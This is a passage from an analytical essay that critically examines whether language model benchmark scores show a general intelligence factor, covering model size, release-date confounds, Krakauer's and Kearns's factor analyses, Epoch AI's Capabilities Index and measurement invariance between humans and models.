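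Gignac co-wrote both papers, but the later one, by Ilić and Gignac, leaves the question open and uses the neutral term "artificial general ability". They cite a challenge that the psychologist Douglas Detterman issued in 2011, after IBM's Watson beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He proposed giving computers an original battery of IQ tests written by experts on human intelligence. In the harder version, programmers could not supply anything afterwards. Ilić and Gignac think modern language models may have met this standard to some extent, because developers know they should not train on the benchmarks. But Ilić and Gignac also note that models often fail to generalise what they have learned and make errors that people easily avoid.

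Gignac and Szodorai based their claim that models lack novel problem solving on systems from 2023 and before, and later results have weakened it. Kearns mentions that language models have since reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. If practising on similar past problems meant that the models' results did not show intelligence, the same would be true of human medallists, who practise on past problems for years.

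The distinction is also less clear in people than the argument requires. CHC theory, which Gignac and Szodorai recommend to computer scientists, counts vocabulary, learned mathematics and reading among the broad abilities. Gignac and Szodorai also remark that the Woodcock-Johnson achievement tests would be better described as an IQ test. If learned knowledge counts towards general intelligence in people, it seems odd to exclude it in models merely because they learned it from more text.

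The psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", in Scientific American's report *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar from people, which would make a single scale of intelligence misleading. By contrast, four researchers writing in *Nature* in 2026 concluded that current systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards", as Daily Nous reported in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They meant how much a system can do, whereas Gignac and Szodorai define artificial general intelligence as the variance that AI systems' scores share across many tasks. Even a population of very weak models could meet that definition,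 so evidence for either claim has little bearing on the other.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which also applies factor analysis to benchmarks, avoids the problem by calling the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive. That seems right if correlations are the only evidence. If some developers train on more exam-like material than others, their models will do better on many benchmarks at once, which will produce a general factor. A real difference in the ability to handle new problems would also produce one, and the correlations could look the same in both cases. Gignac and Szodorai propose an experiment that could show more than the correlations alone, though nobody can run it on people. Researchers could change the processing speed or efficiency of AI systems and see what happens to the correlations between their abilities.

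## How much of the general factor is model size

Language models vary enormously in size. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. A model at the 95th percentile of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) had used 1,321 times as much as a model at the 5th. Adult human brains, by contrast, seldom differ in volume by more than a factor of two. If larger models do better at nearly everything, a general factor could appear simply because the sample contains both very small and very large models.

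Psychologists face a similar problem with age. In a sample that mixed six-year-olds with adults, vocabulary, arithmetic and shoe size would all correlate, because all three increase as children grow up. Psychologists therefore compare people with others of the same age. The early factor analyses of language models did not similarly correct for model size.

### How a spread in size makes scores correlate

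Suppose that a benchmark score is the sum of a part that rises with the logarithm of a model's size and a part unrelated to size or to any other benchmark. If size explains a share R²₁ of the variance in one benchmark and R²₂ in another, the two will correlate at √(R²₁ × R²₂). Compute explained about 32% of the variance in the 809 models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Two benchmarks that each depended on compute that much, and shared nothing else, would correlate at 0.32. Every pair of such benchmarks would correlate positively, but much less strongly than real benchmarks do.

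The result depends heavily on which models are in the sample. For example, scores on two benchmarks might each rise by one unit for every tenfold increase in compute, and otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of one unit. If the logarithm of compute follows a bell curve with the 1,321-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found, the two benchmarks correlate at 0.47, but the correlation falls to 0.08 if the spread is only tenfold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, similarly points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

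Size can produce a general factor even if it helps some abilities more than others. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), size explained 81% of the variance in models' recall of facts but only about half of the variance in their linguistic competence. By the formula above, size alone would make the two correlate at about 0.64, and factual recall would have the higher loading on the general factor.

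### Copies and shared training data

Many models are related. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found family trees with many generations of derivatives, whose members resemble each other. Some relationships are hard to detect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection.

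Copies of models do not necessarily raise the correlations between benchmarks. If every model in a sample appeared ten times, the correlations would stay the same, though the sample would look ten times larger than it was. But if some models have far more copies than others, a cluster of relatives can produce a factor of its own. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found only a marginal excess of structure beyond overall skill after correcting for the models' biases toward particular answer letters. It traced this excess to two pairs of near-duplicates and one very small model. *BenchScope* (2026) reports that on a set of programming tasks, only the first two components were reproducible across different subsets of the models. One of the later components separated a single Llama family from models of GPT-4's class. Copies therefore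 seem more likely to distort the smaller factors, which are the ones that might match human broad abilities, than the general factor.

Training data can contribute to the general factor only where it differs between models. The factor comes from correlations between tests across models, and text that every model was trained on equally cannot explain why one model outscores another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, perhaps partly because the three had learned from much of the same text. Those correlations are between models across questions, so they do not show that shared text produces a general factor.

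### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, training data or compute. Researchers usually fit one by training several models of different sizes, which is expensive. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the benchmark scores of 77 public models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpreted the three components as general capability, reasoning (mainly mathematics and code) and programming.

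Within a family, the first component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is less impressive than it sounds, since most families have only three to five sizes. The lines also differed from family to family. In symbols, the capability *S* of a model in family *f* is

*S* ≈ *θ*_f × log(compute) + *ν*_f,

where the two constants describe how efficiently that family converts compute into capability.

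Ruan and colleagues also used the components to predict scores on other tasks, such as unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. They generally fitted the formula to 47 models trained with relatively little compute and tested it on 30 larger ones. The components predicted scores much better than compute did, because the same compute yields more capability in some model families than in others. The components of weaker models also predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, which require a model to take actions over many steps. The first component seems closer to a measure of effective size, which combines how much compute a developer used with how well they used it. If it were only a stand-in for compute, it could not have predicted new tasks better than compute itself.

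### Kearns's attempt to separate size from ability

Kearns argues that the general factor is "best explained as a proxy for model scale". He analysed 4,395 models from a later version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, using their scores on 19 multiple-choice subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. He did not remove near-copies, so his sample contains much less independent information than 4,395 distinct models would.

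The 19 subtasks had an average correlation of 0.64. The highest, 0.93, was between answering questions about a table of penguins and answering questions about coloured objects, which both involve looking up items in a list. Kearns fitted a curve for each subtask that predicted the score from the number of parameters, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Most of the positive manifold remained, although a few pairs of subtasks now correlated slightly negatively.

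The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 understates the role of size, because removing size also shrinks the variance of each score, and a correlation is relative to the variance that remains. If size explains the same share R² of the variance in every subtask, the remaining correlation is (0.64 − R²) / (1 − R²), which equals 0.48 when R² is about 0.31. That value is plausible, since Kearns's figures for single subtasks range from 0.12 to 0.52. By this rough calculation, size accounts for about 0.31 of the original 0.64, or about half of what the subtasks share.

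Kearns uses factor models to make a stronger claim. A plain model of the raw scores had one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. His "structured capabilities model" let size influence the factors directly and also used a logistic link, which assumes that scores start near chance for weak models, rise steeply, then level off near 100%. Three substantial factors replaced the dominant one. Kearns concludes that explicitly including size exposed the dominant factor as illusory.

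Because he made two changes, all four combinations need to be compared. The table lists every factor he reports as accounting for more than a tenth of the shared variance.

| Model | Shares of the shared variance | How much of each factor size explains |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, no size term | 72%, 16% | 47%, 42% |
| Raw scores, size term | Not reported | Not reported |
| Logistic link, no size term | 41%, 37%, 14% | 53%, 37%, 39% |
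| Logistic link, size term | 41%, 36%, 14% | 38%, 55%, 42% |

The dominant factor disappeared before Kearns added model size. With the logistic link alone, the factors' shares were 41%, 37% and 14%, and adding size changed only one of them, by one percentage point. He doesn't report size without the link, which might have shown some effect of size, but in the combinations he does report, the link accounts for the dominant factor's disappearance.

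Using such a link is well justified and improved the fit, but it also magnifies noise in the scores of weak models. On two-option questions, where guessing gives 50%, Kearns's transformation makes a rise from 51% to 55% count about five times as much as a rise from 75% to 79%. Luck alone typically moves a guesser's score on 250 such questions by about three percentage points. Some of the change in the factors could therefore come from the transformation's effect on scores near chance.

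The size term let size predict the factors but did not remove its influence from them. All three large factors in the final model still rise with size. Size explains 55% of the variance in one of them, compared with 47% for the supposedly illusory dominant factor, so by the same standard this new factor would be a better proxy for size than the dominant one.

This also means a general factor could still exist one level up, in a second-order model, if the three factors correlate. Kearns's method allowed them to correlate, but he does not report the correlations. If the three shared only size, they would correlate at roughly 0.40 to 0.48, and anything else they shared could raise the correlations. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a related analysis on newer models, adjusting for release date instead of parameter count. He extracted three factors for comparison, although the standard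 rules supported only one, and found that they remained strongly correlated after the adjustment.

The three factors do not closely match human categories either. The first covers counting objects, working out dates and recommending films, which fall under different abilities in CHC theory. The second includes sarcasm, humorous misspellings and some logic puzzles. The third looks most like a human category, because it covers tasks such as keeping track of objects as people swap them, which resembles working memory. However, Kearns notes that the first factor begins to rise in small models, the second in larger ones and the third mostly in the largest. The factors may therefore be levels of difficulty rather than kinds of ability.

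### Whether separating size improves prediction

Kearns also tested whether his factors predict results on unseen tasks. He left out one subtask at a time, derived capability scores from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of the models to learn how those scores related to the missing subtask. He then predicted how the top 20% would do on that subtask. The table gives the average squared error, so lower is better.

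| Predictor | Average test error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's factors | 1.156 |
| Principal components, as in Ruan and colleagues' method | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's factors predicted 12 of the 19 subtasks more accurately than the components did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That p-value is probably too high, because it matches a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, even though both methods predicted the same subtasks. A paired comparison of his published errors gives about 0.18, which is still not significant. Most of the gap comes from one subtask, which asks when a person was free during the day. Without it, the averages are 0.89 and 0.99.

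Even if Kearns's factors had clearly beaten the components, that would not have shown that separating out size helps, because the two methods differ in other ways. Kearns's method allows for measurement error in each subtask and uses transformed scores, while the components come from raw scores. To show that separating out size helps, he would have needed to compare his factors with the same kind of factors without the size term. The largest difference in the table is between parameter count and everything else. A model's results on other tasks contain much information about its abilities that its size does not.

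### What else could lie behind it

Some of what remains after removing parameter count is probably still due to scale, because compute also depends on the amount of training text, which can differ greatly between models with the same parameter count. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, include both quantities and a separate effect for each model family. They found that no single scaling law describes all skills.

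Developers also differ in how well they use their compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 34% of the differences in MMLU-Pro scores to the developer, depending on which models they include, and 3 to 10% to progress shared across the industry. A further 32 to 47% is specific to single models. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Differences in data or training methods will strengthen the general factor if they affect results on every task, but will produce group factors if they affect only some. There are signs of a group factor in mathematics, where the same efficiency gap is 186-fold, perhaps because some developers focused on it.

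Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two ways a general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI finds a little evidence for the contingent world in a second, barely significant component on which Anthropic's Claude models score high. This component has positive weights on agent tasks and negative weights on vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's apparent priorities. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) also connects its second component to how much a model has trained on each kind of task, although 131 of its 133 benchmarks correlate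 positively with its first component.

Comparing models derived from the same base model holds size constant, since they share its parameter count and original training data. Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) did this for four base models in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, and identified general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematics as three linked capabilities. To test one of the links, they trained three base models on about 500 examples of following instructions, and the models' scores on hard mathematics problems rose. Part of a mathematics score may therefore reflect whether a model follows instructions, which would help explain why mathematics scores correlate with scores in other subjects. The structure is not entirely stable, however, because the first capability became a trade-off between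 reasoning and following instructions when they added two smaller base models.

A controlled experiment could separate these causes better than leaderboard data can. Researchers could train 60 small models, one for each combination of five sizes, four mixtures of training data and three training methods, and give them all the same tests. Correlations among the 12 models of each size would show how much of the general factor remains when size is constant. The researchers could then do the same for data and for training method. They could also give some models extra training in a single subject and check whether results in distant subjects improve, which would help distinguish a deep world from a contingent one.

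How much of the general factor is due to model size would depend on the range of sizes researchers chose. Size would probably account for most of the factor if the largest model had a thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, but for very little if it had only twice as many. To compare the general factor in models with g in people, researchers would have to specify a range of sizes, just as psychologists specify a range of ages.

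## How the general factor changed between 2019 and 2026

Release date creates much the same problem as model size, because models from 2025 beat models from 2020 at nearly everything. Release dates also let researchers measure whether the general factor grows or shrinks from one generation of models to the next, which takes decades in people. David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute tried to do this in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

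He collected the published scores of 39 major models on 14 benchmarks, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to releases in December 2025. By his count, only 42% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score, because early models were never tested on the newer benchmarks and developers stopped running the older ones. His main analysis covers the 19 models with scores on all five of MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Leaving out GPQA Diamond raises the number to 22. OpenAI's o1-preview (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) have the highest general scores, so the 19 probably include few or no later models.

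### How much of the first component is release date

Principal components analysis gives each component an eigenvalue, which is the variance it captures in units where each benchmark contributes 1. Krakauer's five eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03, so the first component captured 90% of the variance. He summarises such a list by its effective dimensionality:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues).

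The measure would be 5 if all five eigenvalues were equal and 1 if a single component captured all the variance. The reported values give 5.03² / 20.39, or about 1.2, so by this measure the five benchmarks distinguish the models in hardly more ways than one benchmark would. But because the measure squares the eigenvalues, small components barely affect it, even one that reflects a real ability and explains 5% of the variance.

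Krakauer also reports that the effective dimensionality of these five benchmarks rose from 1.3 to 1.9 as newer models joined the sample, and he suggests that a new dimension of ability was emerging. The 1.9 figure can't be right for the 19 models. If one component has 90% of the variance, the effective dimensionality is at most 1 / 0.9², which is again about 1.2. The higher figure may come from an earlier, smaller version of the dataset, since Krakauer says he later added scores.

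To account for release date, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model's score was above or below the line. Release date explained from 47% (GSM8K) to 72% (GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After this adjustment, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten correlations stayed positive and parallel analysis still supported exactly one factor.

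The drop of 13 percentage points understates the role of date, for the same reason that Kearns's figures understated the role of size. With nearly equal weights, a first eigenvalue of 4.50 implies an average correlation of (4.50 − 1) / 4, or about 0.875, and after the adjustment the average was 0.71. If date explains the same share R² of every benchmark, then (0.875 − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.71, which gives an R² of about 0.57. Release date would then account for roughly two-thirds of what the benchmarks share. Part of the remainder could also be due to date, because a straight line doesn't fit scores that rise slowly at first, then faster, and then level off. But date is a stand-in for the computing power, data and training methods that improved over these years, so adjusting for it also removes some of whatever makes a model generally capable.

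### Whether the general factor fell

The "fall" in Krakauer's title comes from dividing the models into four periods and analysing each period separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
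| After September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

He thinks this happened because all the developers took the same approach until early 2024, training larger models on more text, and then began to specialise. The last period starts with the first reasoning models, which OpenAI and others trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

The last period has only four models, which is far too few to support this. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not run a parallel analysis on that period, but his results for the other periods suggest what it would have shown. With seven models and four benchmarks, random scores produce a first component that explains 64% or more of the variance one time in twenty. With four models, they would do so much more often. If four models had unrelated scores, the squared correlation between any two benchmarks would still average 1/3 by chance, giving an effective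 dimensionality of about 2. The last period's figures imply 1.9. Only the average correlation of 0.43 doesn't look like chance, because it should be near zero for unrelated scores.

Krakauer gives more weight to a second eigenvalue of 1.88 in the last period, because a common rule keeps any factor whose eigenvalue is above 1. But 1.88 is too high, because the eigenvalues of four benchmarks add up to 4, and if the first takes 64%, only 1.44 is left for the others. His formula divides by the number of models in one step and by one fewer in the next, which inflates every eigenvalue, by a third when there are four models. The same error made the first period, with three models, seem to have a second factor too, with an eigenvalue of 1.24 instead of about 0.8.

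The drop between the second and third periods is based on more models, and it is slightly larger with GPQA Diamond included (from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period). Krakauer argues that it must reflect real divergence, because models released within six months of each other show almost no time trend. That is true of the third period, but the second lasted thirteen months. MATH scores were rising by 34 percentage points a year across his sample, so a longer period will include a wider range of ability, which raises correlations. The samples are also small enough for chance to matter. For a single pair of benchmarks, a fall in correlation from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven is less than one standard error, and averaging over six pairs reduces the error only a little when the pairs come from the same models.

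When Krakauer instead added the models one at a time in order of release, hardly anything changed. On the four benchmarks, the first component peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. A test for sudden shifts found one in early 2024 (p = 0.004), but he warns that the test doesn't account for each step sharing all but one of its models with the step before. As he also points out, the early models dominate the pooled sample and could hide a late decline, so the pooled analysis can't show whether one occurred.

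The result he considers most consequential is that the direction of the first component turned by 6.4 degrees when DeepSeek's V3 model joined the five-benchmark sample. He interprets this as a change in what it means for a model to be generally intelligent. But the cosine of 6.4 degrees is 0.994, so the old and new weights were almost identical. There is also no sign of a collapse in a much larger sample, the 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which still yielded a single factor.

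### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer then removed the first component from the five-benchmark scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that the general factor hides specialisation, with gains in one ability coming at the expense of another. The negative average is not evidence for this, because it follows arithmetically from removing the first component.

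If five benchmarks are each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and all have equal weights in the first component, removing that component means subtracting each model's average from its five scores. A model with scores of 1.3, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.7 has an average of 1.0, which leaves 0.3, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.3. These remainders always add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark must be below it on at least one other.

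Call the leftovers *e*₁ to *e*₅. Since their sum is always zero, it has no variance:

0 = Var(*e*₁ + … + *e*₅) = (the 5 variances) + (the 20 covariances, counting each pair twice).

If each leftover has the same variance *v*, the 20 covariances must add up to −5*v*. They therefore average −*v*/4, which makes the average correlation −1/4. For *K* benchmarks, the average correlation is −1/(*K* − 1). Krakauer's weights all lie between 0.44 and 0.46, close enough to equal that his average had to be near −0.25 whether or not the models specialise.

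What can count as evidence is how the single pairs vary around −0.25. The table gives the eight that Krakauer reports.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation after removing the first component | Difference from −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and GPQA Diamond | +0.59 | +0.84 |
| GSM8K and HumanEval | +0.53 | +0.78 |
| MMLU and GSM8K | +0.01 | +0.26 |
| MMLU and GPQA Diamond | −0.15 | +0.10 |
| MMLU and MATH | −0.35 | −0.10 |
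| MMLU and HumanEval | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| HumanEval and GPQA Diamond | −0.68 | −0.43 |
| GSM8K and GPQA Diamond | −0.80 | −0.55 |

Two pairs of benchmarks stand out: MATH and GPQA Diamond, which Krakauer calls a reasoning group, and GSM8K and HumanEval, which he calls an execution group. He describes MMLU as isolated, but its correlations with the other four benchmarks average −0.22, about what any benchmark would show if the data had no underlying pattern.

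Neither group resembles a human category. CHC theory places both competition problems and school arithmetic under quantitative knowledge, yet they fall into opposite groups here. The two pairs missing from the table, MATH with GSM8K and MATH with HumanEval, must average about −0.6 to produce the overall figure. Difficulty explains the division better. Models mastered school arithmetic and short programs early, and their scores then flattened, while scores on competition mathematics and graduate science kept climbing. Benchmarks whose scores flatten or climb at the same time will form pairs like these even if only one ability lies behind all four. Kearns's factors may also reflect difficulty rather than separate abilities, since they began to rise at different model sizes.

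The leftover correlations between pairs of benchmarks are also not very stable. Between the second and third periods, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond dropped from 0.92 to 0.13. Krakauer attributes the drop to specialisation, but with seven models in each period it could easily be noise. The correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond changed less, from −0.74 to −0.77. For the four-benchmark set, Krakauer emphasises that four of the six pairs kept their sign between periods. But all four were negative, and the leftover correlations among four benchmarks have to average about −0.33, so most pairs will be negative in any period.

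### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI analysed a broader and more recent collection of benchmarks soon after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. It used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half of the variance, much less than Krakauer's 90%, probably in part because the benchmarks were much more varied, including science questions, video games, computer-aided design and office work. The benchmarks' weights on this component were all positive, and the twelve largest lay between 0.19 and 0.30, so no one kind of task dominated.

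A parallel analysis put the second component on the border of significance and the rest at the level of noise. These benchmarks have the largest weights in the second component:

| Benchmark | What a model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Carry out tasks in a simulated office | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operate a desktop computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operate a desktop computer | +0.35 |
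| Factorio Learning Environment | Build factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predict simple physical events from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answer questions about videos | −0.35 |

The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI.

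The four benchmarks on the positive side all require a long series of actions towards a goal, which none of the CHC broad abilities covers. The negative side is less coherent. Its two picture and video tests suggest a visual factor, which would match a human category, but it also includes advanced mathematics, and the desktop tests are on the positive side even though a model usually operates a desktop by looking at screenshots. Psychologists would probably think first of planning and the other executive processes to explain the long tasks, but no human theory predicts a contrast between long tasks and a mix of vision and mathematics.

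The component may partly reflect how closely some models are related. The top five include two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and three of the bottom five are variants of GPT-4o. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores, each from the five most similar models. If the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models, these estimates will make Claude models look more alike than they are.

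### One number for general capability

If one component captures most of the differences between models, a single score should describe them fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best-known score of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines 41 benchmarks. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, comes from educational testing, where it makes it possible to compare students who sat different exams:

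expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*))).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how quickly scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the scores alone, without release dates or computing power. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

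Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169. These estimates are uncertain and change as new results come in. Lee had earlier given GPT-6 Astra 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In September data from Epoch AI, the 90% interval for an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, ran from 159 to 166. In the same data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before. General capability can rise faster in this way whether abilities are becoming more or less correlated with one another.

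How much a few points change a model's score depends on the benchmark. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope, so a model six points above that difficulty should score about 62% on WeirdML and 78% on ARC-AGI.

Because the index is an average, it also hides a model's relative strengths and weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra had a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5.1, 166 to 164. In Lee's breakdown, however, Astra scored 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A software company that chose by overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purposes. Their successors, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie at the top of the index, yet Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on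 GDPx*, found GPT-6.2 Astra best overall on 206 professional tasks and poor at software engineering.

Narrower indexes have the same weakness. On a coding index from Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored seven points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it did worse on one component benchmark (68% against 72%).

A high value on the index also doesn't show how close a model is to doing a particular job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research, and the leading models earned 65% of the marks on average. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next generation of models did not reach the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

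Epoch AI defends the single scale by arguing that it predicts models' benchmark scores very well. This is good evidence that one dimension explains much of the variation in scores. But it can't show whether the general factor has weakened, because the formula gives each model only one capability value, and a model that is strong in some areas and weak in others gets a value somewhere in the middle.

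### A test battery that keeps changing

Psychologists can use the same vocabulary test for decades, but AI benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means the best models score too close to full marks for the test to distinguish them. Saturation weakens correlations even if the models' abilities haven't changed. Suppose several models score around 95% on a benchmark with 164 questions, the length of HumanEval. Luck alone moves each score by about 1.7 percentage points. If the models' true scores differ by only about 2 points, just 58% of the variance in observed scores reflects real differences between the models. Two such benchmarks with a true correlation of 0.9 would have an observed correlation of about 0.52, not far from the 0.43 in Krakauer's last period.

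Developers then stop reporting the saturated benchmark and turn to harder ones, which changes the makeup of the general factor. In Krakauer's table, 77% of the models have an MMLU score but only 21% have a score on SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of fixing real software. When he added one newer benchmark, MMLU-Pro, to his five, the number of models with complete scores fell from 19 to 9, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. The loss of ten models and the new benchmark could each have contributed to the fall in share, which is as large as the one he attributes to a new era of AI.

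Newer tests also saturate. FrontierMath Tier 4 was one of the seven benchmarks that defined Claudiness, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on it. Future models can hardly differ on it, so an analysis of them might well find a different second component even if the organisation of abilities hasn't changed.

The replacements are also a biased sample of tasks, because their makers often select questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in eight broad subjects, is an example. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson gave its text-only multiple-choice questions to a range of models and analysed the answers of 29 models to 428 questions. They found one general factor. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variance in the main components, and after they removed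 the general factor, questions from the same subject correlated no more closely than questions from different subjects.

On this exam, mathematics and the humanities fail the grouping criterion. Sharma and colleagues also report that the general factor accounts for 99.8% of what the questions share, but this is much weaker evidence, because they calculated it from a model that allows only one factor, and their formula approaches 100% for any long test. It would still give 98% for 428 questions that each load at just 0.3. The models also answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, and with so much guessing, real differences between subjects could be hard to detect. The exam was least precise among the strongest models, and none of the 29 models solved any of another 85 questions.

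The Epoch Capabilities Index compares models despite this turnover by linking benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. If one group of models has scores on tests A and B, and a later group has scores on B and C, then B connects A with C. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so that each estimate uses some tests that are neither far too hard nor far too easy for the model. It can therefore place LLaMA-7B, a model from February 2023, at 96 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 even if the two share almost no usable tests. But the links work only if every test in the chain measures the same ability. Early benchmarks mostly tested exam questions and everyday common sense, while many recent ones involve hours of programming or operating a computer, so a point gained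 in 2026 may not reflect the same ability as one gained in 2023.

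## Human cognitive tests given to language models

A person's score can be compared with a model's only if the test measures the same ability in both. This is harder to ensure for a person and a model than for two generations of models, which are far more alike.

### When the same score means the same thing

Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance. A test has it if two test-takers with the same level of ability have the same chance of every possible score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, following a definition that the psychologist William Meredith gave in 1993,

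*F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ* = *y*),

where *F* is the distribution of scores *X*, *ξ* is the ability, *y* is some level of it, and *g* is the group. Once the ability is known, learning the group should tell a psychologist nothing more about the score.

In factor analysis, the score on test *i* is *αᵢ* + *λᵢ* × *F* plus noise, where *F* is now the factor, *λᵢ* is the loading and *αᵢ* is the expected score when *F* is zero. The condition is that *αᵢ* and *λᵢ* are the same for people and models. Suppose the expected score on a test is 50 + 10*F* for people and 70 + 10*F* for models. The loadings match, so the test ranks the members of each group correctly. But a score of 70 puts a person two units above zero on *F* and a model at zero. If the loadings also differ, the same gap between two scores corresponds to different gaps in *F* in the two groups.

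Researchers have to estimate these numbers from the scores because they can't observe the ability directly. If every test in a battery were 20 points easier for models, for reasons unrelated to the ability, the scores would look exactly as if models had more of the ability, however much data researchers collected. A check for invariance can only pick out tests that are out of line with the others, so researchers have to assume that at least one test works the same way for both groups. This is a much bigger assumption for people and language models than for, say, French and German adults, because models have no bodies or childhoods and were instead trained on much of the internet.

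Psychologists calibrate a test on a sample from a defined population, such as English-speaking adults. Nobody has defined an equivalent population of models, and researchers don't agree on whether one model corresponds to one person or to a population.

*Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) takes the second view in a worked example from personality testing. In a sample of 470 people, the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness. When GPT-4 was given the same questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25. Open-mindedness therefore explained 36% of the variance in people's answers to that statement and about 6% in GPT-4's.

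This evidence is weaker than it looks. The human figure comes from differences among 470 people, while GPT-4's comes from random variation in one model's answers. If one person filled in a questionnaire 100 times, the answers probably wouldn't show the usual personality factors either. Sühr and his co-workers acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable. The example also concerns propensities rather than abilities, but it does illustrate the kind of check that most studies of models skip.

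### Whether to use human tests at all

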